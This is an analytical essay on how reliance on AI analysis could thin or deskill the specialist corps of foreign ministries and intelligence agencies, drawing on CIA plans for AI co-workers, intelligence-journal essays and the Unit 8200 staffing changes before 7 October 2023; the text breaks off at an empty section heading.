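# Atrophy of in-house analytic expertise in foreign ministries and intelligence agencies

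## What foreign-affairs specialists do and how reliance on AI could thin their ranks

Foreign ministries and intelligence agencies employ specialists to work out what is happening in other countries and to tell ministers how far they can rely on the answer. Some have area expertise, which is deep knowledge of the language, history, politics and leading people of one country or region. Others know a technology, such as rocket engines or uranium enrichment. The specialist corps of a ministry or agency consists of the experts on its own staff, not the outside professors and contractors it can consult.

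Over the past few years, foreign ministries and intelligence agencies have begun using AI analysis, meaning summaries, translations, drafts, judgments or forecasts about foreign affairs that an AI system produces. The CIA expects AI to become an everyday "co-worker" for its analysts, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*. The worry is that a government may come to rely on these systems so heavily that its own experts become fewer or less skilled, until nobody inside can tell when the AI is wrong about a country. No public study has yet measured skill loss among intelligence analysts who use AI, so the argument relies on inference from agencies that lost specialists for other reasons and from occupations in which researchers measured skill after automation.

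### The people

The word "analyst" covers several jobs. A desk officer in a foreign ministry handles one country or subject, answers the embassy's messages, drafts the minister's briefs and normally moves to another post after a few years. Research analysts tend to stay with their subject. As of 2024, Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) had ten groups of them, some covering regions and others themes.

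Entry requirements for these specialists are high. In *Senior Research Analysts*, a job advertisement on a University of Texas site, the Foreign Office asked for Russian or Ukrainian at C1, the second-highest of six European proficiency levels, and deep knowledge of the region from university study or working there. It also promised time for research visits, since such knowledge goes out of date. In another notice, *Principal Research Analysts*, it sought two experts on French-speaking Africa to supply "historical context, institutional memory, advice and challenge". The challenge matters most here, because the ministry was hiring people to tell its senior policy makers when they were mistaken.

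Linguists translate intercepts, broadcasts and documents, and good ones also notice a regional accent or a phrase borrowed from an old speech. Technical specialists work mostly in intelligence agencies, where they use a photograph of a test stand or a list of imported parts to assess what a weapon can do.

This work requires relatively few people. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes Britain's national assessments, puts the total number of intelligence analysts across government at a little over 1,700. The US State Department has its own analysis office, the Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR). For any one country, there may be only a handful of people who know it well.

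### From a source to the minister's desk

According to *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article on the CIA's website, US agencies have followed a cycle of collection, processing, analysis and dissemination for more than 80 years. To see how the cycle works, suppose an engineer in a hostile country tells a British intelligence officer that his institute has received parts for a new missile motor.

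The officer writes down what the engineer said, or an interpreter's version of it. A linguist with the recording can immediately object that the verb meant "ordered", not "received". The collecting agency then has to validate the report by checking whether the engineer could know what he claims to know, whether he has a reason to invent it, and whether someone is feeding it to him. A technical specialist can also object at this stage if no propulsion engineer would describe the part that way.

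Specialists then analyze the report by comparing it with intercepts, satellite photographs and trade records. The analysis depends on having the right specialist. During the Second World War, Britain's leading rocket expert judged that the object visible on German test stands could not be a rocket. He knew only solid-fuel rockets, and a solid-fuel rocket of that size was indeed impractical. The object was the V-2, which burned liquid fuel, and Britain had no expert on liquid-fuel engines.

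Assessment adds judgment to analysis. The Joint Intelligence Organisation compares analysis to fitting jigsaw pieces together, and assessment to understanding the picture when some pieces are missing. Its all-source analysis combines secret reports, intercepts, imagery and public material. Experts from other departments can argue over the draft. A research analyst might point out, for example, that the institute announces a new missile every year just before the budget. Senior officials on the Joint Intelligence Committee then review and endorse the text. A desk officer may add a covering note when it goes to the minister, and has the last chance to notice that "may have ordered" has become "has ordered".

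American practice puts more of this in writing. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, sets out a common tradecraft, the methods and standards analysts follow when they weigh evidence and state confidence. "Likely" must mean a probability of 55 to 80 percent, and "very likely" 80 to 95. Analysts must distinguish the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and conclusions, weigh plausible alternatives, and bring significant disagreements to the reader's attention. A specialist can therefore object to a single word, and everyone knows how much changing it would alter the judgment. British assessments at the time of the Iraq war carried no minority reports. The committee could set out alternative readings if all its members found them tenable, but objections that failed to persuade the committee did not appear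 in the assessment.

AI can now be used at nearly every stage of the work. It can translate recordings, rank intercepts, summarise trade records, draft assessments and cut them to a page. At each step it takes over, a specialist used to read the material and might have questioned it.

### What an independent check requires

An independent check is a review by someone who can reach a judgment from the evidence without using the system under review. Reading an AI's draft to see whether it makes sense is not an independent check. The reviewer needs access to the evidence, the skill to interpret it, time, and enough standing to dissent.

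A British case shows that a specialist's check can fail for lack of time and access, even when no AI is involved. In September 2002 the government was preparing a public dossier on Iraq's weapons. Brian Jones, who headed the Defence Intelligence Staff branch that dealt with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, returned from leave on the 18th, six days before publication. His staff were worried that some of the dossier's judgments went further than the intelligence supported. Jones had the skill to assess the judgments and enough standing to put his objections in writing the next day, but he had very little time and could not see all the evidence. His managers told him that a sensitive report, which he was not allowed to read, justified the firm language about chemical weapons production. The report came from a new and untried source, and the Secret Intelligence Service withdrew it as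 unreliable in July 2003.

AI gives the problem of access a new form. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, argued that a US analyst could use a generative tool and still meet the directive's standards only if the tool cited source documents, so that the analyst could recreate the finding, and kept facts separate from characterisation. In his example, a surveillance report describes a man driving through stop lights, going the wrong way down a one-way street and pulling over. If the tool's summary includes only that he drove "evasively", the tool has made a judgment that belonged to the analyst.

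McMahon, himself a government analyst, also raises the harder problem that analysts may not know when an AI tool produced the findings they are building on. Two experts who start from the same machine translation will tend to agree, but if the translation is wrong, their agreement does not make their conclusions any more reliable.

Analysts' standing depends partly on rules. The ODNI directive provides an ombuds, an independent senior official who can hear analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure in confidence after their own agency's procedures have failed them. McMahon wants the directive to also require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their own independent judgment and explain their reasoning. That seems sensible, but such a rule cannot give analysts the knowledge they need to judge independently.

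Experts may still fail to apply what they know. Even a first-rate expert can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. McMahon cites studies of office workers who fell "asleep at the wheel" and let the tool's judgment replace their own. An analyst who does this still has the skill, but whether it survives years of the habit is a separate question.

### Four routes to a thinner corps

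Reliance on AI could reduce the number of skilled specialists in four ways. Specialists could lose their skills through disuse, junior staff could fail to acquire them, ministries and agencies could stop funding the posts, and specialists could leave because their advice no longer influences decisions. Each possibility needs its own test because evidence for one would not be evidence for the others.

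Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person once had because a machine now does the task. Natali (2025), writing about medicine, attributes it to reduced practice. In an essay for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, the intelligence scholar Philip Baxter argues that handing thought over to AI will erode analysts' rigour however much the algorithms improve. He bases this on early research into critical thinking in general, not on tests of analysts. There is firmer evidence from medicine. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that endoscopists who had grown used to AI found fewer precancerous growths when they lost access to it.

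Showing that disuse erodes skills in a ministry would require testing the same analysts without AI before the tool arrived and again a year or two later, alongside colleagues who had not used it. Graders who did not know which group each analyst was in would mark, for example, an unaided translation and a short assessment written from raw reports. Language is the obvious place to start because governments already grade it. The test should also include an AI draft with planted errors. An analyst who misses an error in the draft but answers the same question correctly from the documents has a problem with attention that more language practice will not fix.

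Never-skilling is the failure of newcomers to acquire a skill because a machine does the work they would have learned it from. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) likens it to learning to drive with the autopilot always on, and warns that trainees whose own reasoning is underdeveloped make fragile overseers. Natali calls a closely related danger "upskilling inhibition". In foreign affairs, the tasks at stake are dull: translating the provincial press, compiling chronologies, and writing first drafts for senior colleagues to rewrite. A manager would hand these tasks to a machine first, but beginners learn from them, for instance, which newspapers belong to which ministers' relatives.

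The damage may stay hidden for years. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), a paper on product development, argues that the gap stays invisible until a novel problem calls for judgment that nobody in the organisation has had to build. Evidence of such damage is still limited. According to Monnerat's *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, a Nature Medicine article on the subject concedes that direct causal evidence in clinical trainees is still lacking. In software, *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) finds that most research has looked at productivity and team dynamics, and very little at how juniors become experts.

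Testing for never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill in the first place, requires comparing cohorts. Analysts who trained before AI and analysts who trained with it would do the same tasks unaided, each after three years' service. Weaker results in the later cohort would suggest never-skilling, provided the ministry had not meanwhile lowered its entry standards or lost the senior staff who taught new analysts. A before-and-after test of individuals would miss the effect, since a person who never had the skill shows no decline.

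Planners can cut expert posts because they assume AI will cover the work, even if the remaining experts are as skilled as ever. The shortage of military linguists shows why this assumption is tempting. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs* (2026) reports that fewer than 500 people across Britain's armed services held a language at professional working level or above in 2016, and that only three of eight active-duty US Army special operations formations met their language target in 2023. It suggests that planners short of linguists may welcome AI. But decisions unrelated to AI contributed substantially to the British shortage, including making languages optional for sixteen-year-olds in 2004 and trimming the budget for linguist courses after 2010.

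A falling headcount does not by itself show that AI is replacing specialists. *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the US Senior Foreign Service, the top rank of American diplomats, fell from about 1,200 in January 2025 to 725 in October 2026. Attributing that decline to AI would require further proof, such as a staffing plan that cancels a vacancy because a translation tool exists, or a budget line that moves money from salaries to licences. Staff cuts can also come before reliance on AI. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes an IT official at the US Agriculture Department who said that staff cuts had made human involvement "untenable". A foreign ministry that cut staff first and automated afterwards could end up in the same position.

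Loss of status is the least visible way that reliance on AI could thin the ranks of specialists. At a University of Virginia conference in April 2026, Rebecca Hersman, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, said that decision makers frustrated by the opaque sources behind intelligence conclusions may turn to their own language models as trusted advisers (NSDPI, *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI*, 2026). If she is right, a minister could have an answer about Iran before the Iran analyst has started work, and could come to see the analyst's slower, more hedged paper as a nuisance. Analysts who are sidelined in this way may leave, because people with rare languages and a security clearance can find other work.

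If reliance on AI is driving specialists out, attrition (the share of a workforce that leaves in a year) should rise faster among specialists than among the generalists they work with, and faster in offices whose readers have adopted AI than in offices whose readers have not. A rise in resignations alone would be weak evidence, because pay and politics also drive people out. Exit interviews would help, as would a count of how often policy officials still ask for a specialist's view.

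### Lost skill and lost posts

A ministry's analysts can lose their skills through disuse or never develop them, and budget cuts and loss of status can reduce the number of analysts. Either problem can occur without the other. The ministry's own statistics will usually show only the fall in numbers, because personnel departments count posts and not what the people in them can do unaided.

Faded skills and lost posts need different remedies. Analysts whose skills have faded need practice, such as regular work without AI, language tests that count towards promotion, and first drafts that juniors write before seeing the AI's version. This takes time but no new staff. Restoring lost posts takes money, recruitment and careers that specialists would want to stay in, and training the remaining staff will not make up for the lack of a Pashto speaker. The two problems also reinforce each other, because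 juniors lose a teacher whenever a senior specialist leaves.

### The case that AI deepens expertise

Many serious people think AI will have the opposite effect. Analysts now have more material than they can read, and they spend much of their day sorting it. The US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, wants AI to take over some of this work. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects tasks that take days or weeks to go "much faster". At the Virginia conference, the former intelligence executive Wayne McCool said that much of the US intelligence community had used AI for years to help analysts digest overwhelming amounts of data. A Russia analyst who no longer spends the morning skimming might spend it interviewing émigrés or reading one important speech closely in the original.

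Other trades offer some support for this. Senior software engineers often work faster and better with AI, Matt Beane of the University of California at Santa Barbara told Communications of the ACM, but he fears that the same tools sabotage younger workers who would otherwise learn beside experts. The design of the tools may also matter. According to the Nature Medicine article that Monnerat summarises, systems that ask questions and give feedback, rather than hand over a diagnosis, may support reasoning. A tutor of that kind could take a new analyst through forty years of a country's politics more patiently than a busy colleague could.

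If this claim is true, specialists' scores on tests taken without AI should stay level or rise after a ministry adopts it, and they should spend more hours on travel, language and original sources than before. Much depends on whether analysts can use the time AI saves to learn more about the country they cover, or the finance department treats it as a reason to employ fewer of them.

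## AI assistants in the CIA's analytic work

On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, gave one of the few public accounts of how an intelligence agency plans to divide analysis between people and AI. He promised that the AI would not do analysts' thinking for them, but he assigned it several tasks that have traditionally helped analysts learn to think.

### From restrictions to co-workers

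American agencies used AI long before chatbots, mostly to process more material than people could read. *The Incalculable Element* (Brown, 2024) describes machine learning that sorted data from technical sensors and flagged irregularities in overhead surveillance. Generative AI, which writes text, can do part of the analyst's job. Brown found the agencies in heated argument over how quickly and thoroughly to adopt it.

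*The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a joint American and Australian study from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, reported that some managers had banned or severely limited generative AI, partly because they doubted that it added anything to the work of expert analysts. They may have underrated the technology, but they could compare its work with that of their experts, which a manager without experts could not do.

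The main argument for adoption was the volume of material. *AI and Strategic Decision Making* (2024), a report from CETaS, a British research centre on security technology, warned in its foreword that without AI, analysts risked "drowning in data" and missing new dangers. The CIA uses a platform called OSIRIS to handle public material such as broadcasts and social media. According to The Cipher Brief, it summarises large amounts of text and lets analysts question a chatbot about it.

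Ellis also said in his speech that the CIA had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which summarises reporting by Politico, lists data processing and translation among the projects.

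Accounts of that first report differ. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written by AI with no human involvement, and The Decoder calls it fully autonomous. Defense One reports Ellis saying only that AI generated it. An analyst might have chosen the question, picked the sources and read the result before anyone else saw it, or done none of these. "Intelligence report" is also a loose term that could cover a digest of foreign broadcasts or a judgment about a president's intentions. The episode shows that the CIA was willing to let AI write a report, but it is not known whether a specialist would have found mistakes in it.

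The AI co-workers were still a plan in April. Ellis said the agency would build them into all of its analytic platforms. Semafor reported that this would happen within two years, while Defense One reported only that it would happen "in coming years". Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps on their own.

Under his plan, the AI co-workers will sort incoming material, flag trends for analysts to review, help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. The Decoder also lists verifying findings among their tasks. People will still make the important decisions. Verification is the most worrying task, because a co-worker that helped draft a judgment cannot independently check it.

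Earlier in 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to lift restrictions on the use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out its products. Ellis did not name the company in his speech, but he said that the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" constrain it and wanted several suppliers. This would protect the agency if it lost one supplier, but it would not help an office whose analysts always used AI and then had to work without it during a network failure or a security scare.

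### The 2026 reorganisation

At the end of June 2026, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, announced a restructuring to speed up the adoption of new technology. SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026) reports that the digital innovation office became the Directorate of Mission Systems, responsible for cybersecurity and data infrastructure. The restructuring also made offensive cyber operations a core mission and was intended to make commercial technology easier to buy. Ratcliffe cited recent operations in Venezuela and the Middle East as evidence of what technology could do.

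DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, quotes him as saying that a risk-free approach to new technology "doesn't exist" and that the agency had to be aggressive. Correcting course works well when mistakes show up quickly. If a tool leaks data or invents a source, somebody will probably notice within weeks. A decline in analysts' ability to work unaided could take years to appear, and by then the people who remembered the earlier standard might have retired.

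*How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) describes changes at the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency similar to those at the CIA.

*À Langley, John Ratcliffe muscle les opérations au détriment de l'analyse* (Intelligence Online, November 2026) reported that Ratcliffe was strengthening operations at the expense of analysis, and that analysts had noticed the reversal of priorities. The French newsletter presents this as a turn towards offensive action, especially in Latin America. An agency that values analysis less may be quicker to accept cheaper analysis from AI, though the report is not evidence that AI is displacing analysts.

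### What each task used to teach

No agency has published a test of which tasks teach analysts most, so any assessment has to start from what each task requires the analyst to do.

A Korea analyst who reads Pyongyang's newspapers in Korean every day practices the language and learns how the papers normally describe each official, so the analyst notices when a title changes or a name slips down a list of mourners. An analyst who reads only an accurate machine translation can still spot these changes, but has fewer reasons to keep up the Korean needed to question a doubtful phrase. Analysts lose daily practice when machine translation replaces the newspapers they used to read in Korean. They lose none when it is used for thousands of pages that nobody would otherwise have opened, and they gain a great deal of material.

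Analysts learn what is normal through triage, the sorting of incoming reports by importance. New analysts read routine cables about harvests, reshuffles and official visits, and after a year or two they can tell when a visit is unusual. An analyst who sees only what an AI system has flagged gets a distorted picture of the country, because everything looks significant. The system's errors are also hard to notice, since analysts never see the reports it ranks too low. A simple safeguard would be to give each analyst a random sample of unflagged reports every week, which would maintain their sense of the ordinary and show how often the system misses something. Analysts who triage by hand also miss things, for example when they have one morning to read 2,000 messages.

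Summarising a long document forces the writer to decide what to leave out. It also teaches juniors to keep caveats, because reviewers correct them when they drop phrases such as "according to one source". Models can already write fluent summaries, but fluency can hide the gaps. In the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2026), Kenneth Malphurs, a member of the agency's Senior Analytic Service, reported testing a leading model on an old article. He found that, left alone, it made everything "sound slightly more complete than it really was". It tended to replace specific statements with general ones, and admissions of doubt with an authoritative tone. An intelligence summary with those faults would mislead a minister about how much the government knows.

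Key judgments are the conclusions at the start of an assessment, and often the only part a busy reader reads. Ellis's distinction between helping and thinking is weakest for these judgments. To draft one, an analyst has to decide which of perhaps twenty findings matters, how likely it is, and what evidence would change the answer. An AI's first draft already contains a choice on each point. The analyst can overrule those choices, but editing a plausible sentence takes less thought than writing one. Malphurs found his model strongest at preparing and comparing material, and weakest at deciding what mattered and what to omit. By his account, key judgments are therefore among the worst parts of an assessment to start from an AI draft.

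Checking drafts against tradecraft standards is the task that analysts could hand to an AI assistant with the least harm. Much of the check concerns form, such as whether "likely" carries its agreed meaning. A junior analyst could get comments without waiting three days for a reviewer, and would learn much more if the tool pointed out faults and left the repairs to the analyst than if it rewrote the paragraph. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* warns that tradecraft risks becoming a performance, and a draft can satisfy every rule on form and still be wrong about the country. A reviewer who has served there might catch the error and explain it to the author.

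Everyday translation and drafting key judgments therefore look like the riskiest tasks to hand to an AI assistant, and checking for form looks like the safest. This ranking is an inference from the nature of the work, and a trial might overturn it.

### Foreign ministries

Foreign ministries use similar tools for different work. The US State Department, which cut staff in 2025 and 2026, has an internal chatbot called StateChat that employees use to translate, summarise and draft. In a ministry, these routine tasks are also how newcomers get to know a country. A desk officer who takes over Sudan traditionally spends the first weeks reading old telegrams. A chatbot can reduce the file to two pages in a morning, which helps when a minister needs a briefing that day. But an officer who never goes back to the file will not know which predictions the embassy got wrong or which Sudanese politicians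 have changed sides.

Foreign ministries may be more exposed than intelligence agencies because their desk officers change posts every few years. These officers have less expertise to lose, but they also have less time to notice errors in a summary and depend on research analysts to point them out.

British government guidance, *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis*, advises designers to fit the technology to people. It describes analysis as finding things out about the world to decide what to do next, and says that analysts' knowledge matters more than their cleverness. It also recommends evaluating tools in real working conditions as well as in the laboratory. For foreign-policy work, that would mean checking whether officers still open the original documents after six months of using a summariser, since most will open them in a demonstration.

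### The argument inside the profession

*Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, published several essays on AI in June and September 2026. Serving and former officers write most of the journal, and they express their own views, not the agency's. The essays make arguments, some of them good, but none measures whether analysts are losing skill, and no public study had done so as of December 2026.

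Malphurs thinks the profession has faced much of this before. In 1960 Joseph Becker, a pioneer of information technology, wrote an article for the same journal about how computers would affect intelligence work. He expected them to help with storage, retrieval and translation, and described a system that matched incoming cables against "profiles" of words that interested each analyst. He also warned that staff would resist the machine, that retraining would need planning, and that the changeover might take five to seven years. Malphurs asked an AI model to rewrite the article with "AI" in place of "computer", changing as little else as possible.

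In the rewrite, the passages on training, staffing and reorganisation barely changed, while those on hardware became absurd. Becker's remark that the machine "does not 'think'" was a plain description in 1960 but became a disputed claim. Malphurs concludes that many of the hardest questions concern the institution more than the machine. He wants agencies to train officers in how models fail and when not to use them, to fix their data and workflows before expecting much from a good model, and to expect some jobs to shift from writing first drafts towards reviewing and correcting them.

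The comparison is useful, but it offers limited reassurance that analysts will keep their skills. A computer that routed cables in 1960 left analysts to read them and write the assessment. Malphurs himself points out that current systems extend to drafting, translation and comparison, which people once thought machines could not do, and that any analyst can use them without a programmer. If AI writes first drafts, analysts will practise writing them less, and Becker's computer never posed that problem on anything like the same scale.

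Malphurs also used AI to help write his essay. He describes testing arguments, rejecting language that felt wrong and trying many more phrasings than he would have tried alone. His career had taught him what a sound paragraph looks like, so he could tell when the model's text only seemed complete. The same exercise might go very differently for a first-year analyst, and his essay provides no evidence of how.

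Debora Pfaff, who teaches at the National Intelligence University, argues in the June issue that generative AI is a sharper break with the past. Earlier technology gave analysts more data and faster computing, but people still did the reasoning. In her view, generative AI takes part in the reasoning. It helps to frame the question, suggests the first hypotheses, and can contribute at every later stage.

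The most important part of Pfaff's essay for the specialist corps is about mentoring. She warns that writing with AI may reduce the back-and-forth through which junior analysts learn to understand problems and develop judgment. A junior who would once have asked a senior colleague why a general had lost his post can now ask the AI, get a decent answer in ten seconds and avoid looking foolish. But the colleague might also have mentioned that the general's brother-in-law ran the port, and over a year the junior misses a few hundred such remarks.

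AI co-workers could also have the opposite effect. Senior analysts are busy, some are poor teachers, and an AI that handles routine questions could leave more time for the interesting ones. An agency could test this by counting how often seniors and juniors discuss a draft before and after it introduces the AI co-workers, and by testing what the juniors know two years later. Pfaff offers no such figures. Her argument is plausible because it describes how people learn a craft, but the size of the effect is unknown.

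Pfaff also fears that AI will pull analysts towards the most common interpretation. Models are trained on far more text expressing the conventional view of a country than the dissenting one, and analysts in different offices may ask them similar questions. *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* is more hopeful that AI can test alternative hypotheses at scale, provided that standards keep people accountable. Both could be right, because an analyst who asks for a summary may get the mainstream view, while one who asks for the six strongest objections may get several that the office had never considered. To learn whether AI narrows or widens the range of explanations in practice, researchers could give the same evidence to groups with and without AI and count the distinct explanations that each group seriously considers. They should count across each whole group, since each analyst could produce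 a longer list while all the lists grew more alike.

Pfaff supports her argument with the claim that AI cannot think, citing language model output stating that the model cannot generate new knowledge. A model's description of itself is poor evidence either way. Her worry about mentoring does not depend on the claim and may even be stronger without it, because juniors would have less reason to consult a colleague if the AI reasoned superbly.

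She makes five recommendations:

1. Analysts should mark what AI contributed to a product and describe the prompts they used.
2. Agencies should strengthen dissent, devil's advocacy and structured methods that keep human thinking at the centre.
3. They should use several AI models together with human judgment, to avoid convergence on one answer.
4. They should teach analysts about invented facts, bias and overconfidence in AI output.
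5. They should keep logs and hold reviews that can show when an AI-derived judgment led to a mistake.

All five measures seem sensible, and the first would be especially useful to researchers, who cannot study the effects of AI on analysis without knowing where analysts used it. The Cipher Brief reports Ellis as saying that analysts are still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite what AI gives them, so the agency has not yet settled even the first. The fourth has support outside the CIA. Ellison (2026) calls the case for such training pressing in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*. But an analyst who knows that models produce false claims still needs knowledge of Kazakhstan to tell whether a particular claim about its cabinet is false. Pfaff asks how agencies can prevent skills from deteriorating, yet none of her five measures requires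 analysts to work regularly without AI or tests whether they still can. Structured dissent comes closest, but an analyst could ask the AI to write the dissent.

A different proposal might repair some of the damage to mentoring. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* says that finished reports leave out the hypotheses an analyst considered and the doubts about sources. It argues that AI could record all of this in a searchable log. A new analyst could then read how a predecessor had reasoned about a coup in 2019, including the ideas that turned out to be wrong, which would be more useful than a folder of polished papers. The log would preserve human expertise only where a human had done the reasoning. If the AI generated the hypotheses and the analyst chose one, the log would mostly record the AI's work.

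*AI and Expertise*, published in September by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, begins with why decision makers delegate intelligence work. They cannot sit in on a foreign government's deliberations or inspect its missiles, so they rely on an intelligence service to collect and interpret the information. On this view, governments normally depend on other people's skills, and a minister who reads no Persian can safely rely on an analyst who does.

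Suppose a minister who reads no Persian relies on an analyst who reads none either and depends on an AI translation system. The analyst's name is still on the paper, but nobody between the intercept and the minister can check the translation. Delegating a task to AI is therefore fairly safe while someone in the chain could do it unaided, and much less safe once the last such person retires. This is a reason to keep a few people in full practice at each essential task, even if most of their colleagues use AI for it.

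Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo*, also from September, that digital platforms that reward speed and easily read output gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. He blames the working environment, not anyone's intentions. The harm rarely appears as an immediate error. For example, one analyst might send senior readers quick, clear notes every day while a colleague spends a month finding out that the question was wrong. If the first analyst is the one promoted five years later, newcomers are likely to work the same way.

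Edmondson's argument is hard to test because the harm it describes seldom shows, and hurry was a problem in intelligence long before chatbots. But if Edmondson is right, offices that adopt fast AI platforms should publish fewer long studies, admit ignorance less often and promote analysts who write quick pieces. If AI saves analysts enough time, the opposite could happen, and the month-long study might take a week. *The Analytic Edge*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that automation will give analysts more room to apply their expertise, which may well be true for those who already have it.

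Faster analysis may also give specialists fewer chances to object. The CIA article *Emergent Intelligence* proposes replacing the sequence of collection, analysis and dissemination with a continuous exchange in which all three happen at once. A warning could then reach a commander within minutes, but it could also arrive before a linguist has listened to the recording it is based on. That risk is probably worth taking for a missile launch, but almost certainly not for an assessment of whether a regime will last the decade.

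In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, a September essay, former senior CIA analyst Schlickenmaier argues that intelligence agencies need to change quickly. He writes that generative AI has increased the pressure on them to radically change how they serve their readers, and that they could become obsolete before they realize it if they don't. Anyone who wants to protect specialists has reason to take this argument seriously. An agency that maintains its analytic standards but delivers a good paper two days after the minister has decided will soon have trouble defending its budget, and will lose its experts as a result.

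But his warning leaves open which work to automate. Ministers can already get quick, fluent answers about foreign countries from commercial models. They come to an intelligence agency for secret information and for people who can tell them when the quick answer is wrong. An agency that gave up those people to work faster would be competing with commercial models on what the models do best.

The CIA could resolve some of this argument during the next two years by testing how well its analysts work without AI. It is unlikely to install AI co-workers in every office on the same day, so analysts who get them late could serve as a comparison group for those who get them early. The tests would have to begin before the rollout, and the comparison group will be gone once every analyst has a co-worker.

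## Israeli military intelligence before and after 7 October 2023

Israel's army began building AI into its analysts' daily work years before the CIA, which has only just started. Its experience is the closest known case of technology displacing intelligence specialists. Unit 8200, which intercepts communications and is the army's largest unit, spent a decade hiring engineers and reportedly cut its Arabic specialists. The army was unprepared on 7 October 2023, when fighters led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, broke through the border fence, killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

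After the staffing changes, Unit 8200 still had at least one analyst who understood what Hamas was preparing, and she described it in writing three months before the attack. More senior officers did not believe her, so the staffing changes alone may not explain the attack's success.

### Engineers and Arabists in Unit 8200

Most of what the public knows about the staffing changes comes from a Washington Post investigation published in late 2024, which drew on internal documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, many of whom spoke anonymously. One unnamed person said that by October 2023, 60% of the unit's staff worked in engineering and technology, twice as many as ten years earlier. Ynetnews' *'Man replaced by machine'*, a summary of the investigation, interprets this as a doubling of their share. If so, all other staff, including Arabists, fell from about 70% of the unit to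 40%. Their number could still have stayed the same if the unit grew by three-quarters over the decade, but the army does not publish the unit's size.

The evidence of actual cuts comes from three people, also unnamed, who said that the unit had cut Arabic language specialists, removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI, and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. The newspaper does not report how many Arabists left or which targets they had covered.

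Brigadier General Yossi Sariel, who took command in February 2021, wrote *The Human-Machine Team* during a sabbatical year in Washington in 2019 and published it under a pen name. In it he concluded that new technology could, within five years, replace 80% of the intelligence analysts who specialise in foreign languages. This was a forecast rather than a staffing plan, and the unit had been experimenting with data science for more than seven years before he arrived, but as commander he was able to act on it. According to two people, former commanders met to share their worries about a "religious attitude toward AI" in the unit.

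Sariel had a real problem, because the unit was collecting far more calls and messages than its people could review. Software could search thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide buried rockets, and finish a week's work in 30 minutes. Aviv Kohavi, the chief of staff who had appointed Sariel, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day. But analysts could not learn from a list of launchers and tunnels whether Hamas's leaders wanted a war.

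The software had more trouble with language. Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, Arabic for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and the system could not tell a coded conversation from one about fruit. An Arabist who had listened to the same man for a year would have had a better chance. Two former senior military leaders said an internal audit had found that some of the Arabic software misinterpreted important slang, so the unit had evidence that the software could not fully replace its linguists.

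The unit's reports also made the software hard to check because they did not show senior commanders whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One former senior official doubted that the people preparing the reports always knew. McMahon worried that American analysts might build on AI findings without realising it, which had apparently already happened in Israel.

The most serious allegation concerns what people in the unit called its "culture of warning", which had let low-level analysts bypass their immediate bosses and take a concern straight to senior commanders. Two former senior military leaders told The Washington Post that the emphasis on technology had weakened this culture, and that this was a significant reason for the surprise on 7 October. They cited an experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plans but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders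 in time. The explanation is plausible, since commanders who trust their systems may have less patience for a junior analyst's hunch. But the account depends on two people looking back after a disaster, and former commanders have reasons to blame a successor's reforms.

In its quoted reply, the army said that claims that its use of AI endangered lives were "off the mark", and that the tools had made a human-led process more accurate. An intelligence official added that an officer had to approve every recommendation. Neither addressed the number of Arabists or the treatment of junior analysts. Sariel and Kohavi declined to comment.

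In July 2026 Roni Numa, a reserve major general who heads the army's investigation into its handling of Hamas's invasion plan, spoke publicly about it for the first time. According to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026), he was "very shocked" to find that serious people in the units had believed speech-to-text software could replace the soldiers who listened to intercepts. Such software transcribes the words, but an Arabist also hears whether the speaker is joking, frightened or quoting scripture. Numa did not say how far the units had carried out this replacement, and his investigation was still under way.

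The Jerusalem Post's *Shin Bet to establish Islamic studies program* (2026) gives a broader explanation, again from unnamed intelligence sources. As Israel became better at intercepting calls, emails and WhatsApp messages, its agencies saw less need to understand Islam, and their specialists' expertise deteriorated. On this account, officers came to think they knew an enemy because they could read his messages every day, and the damage began well before chatbots were available.

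### What the analysts knew

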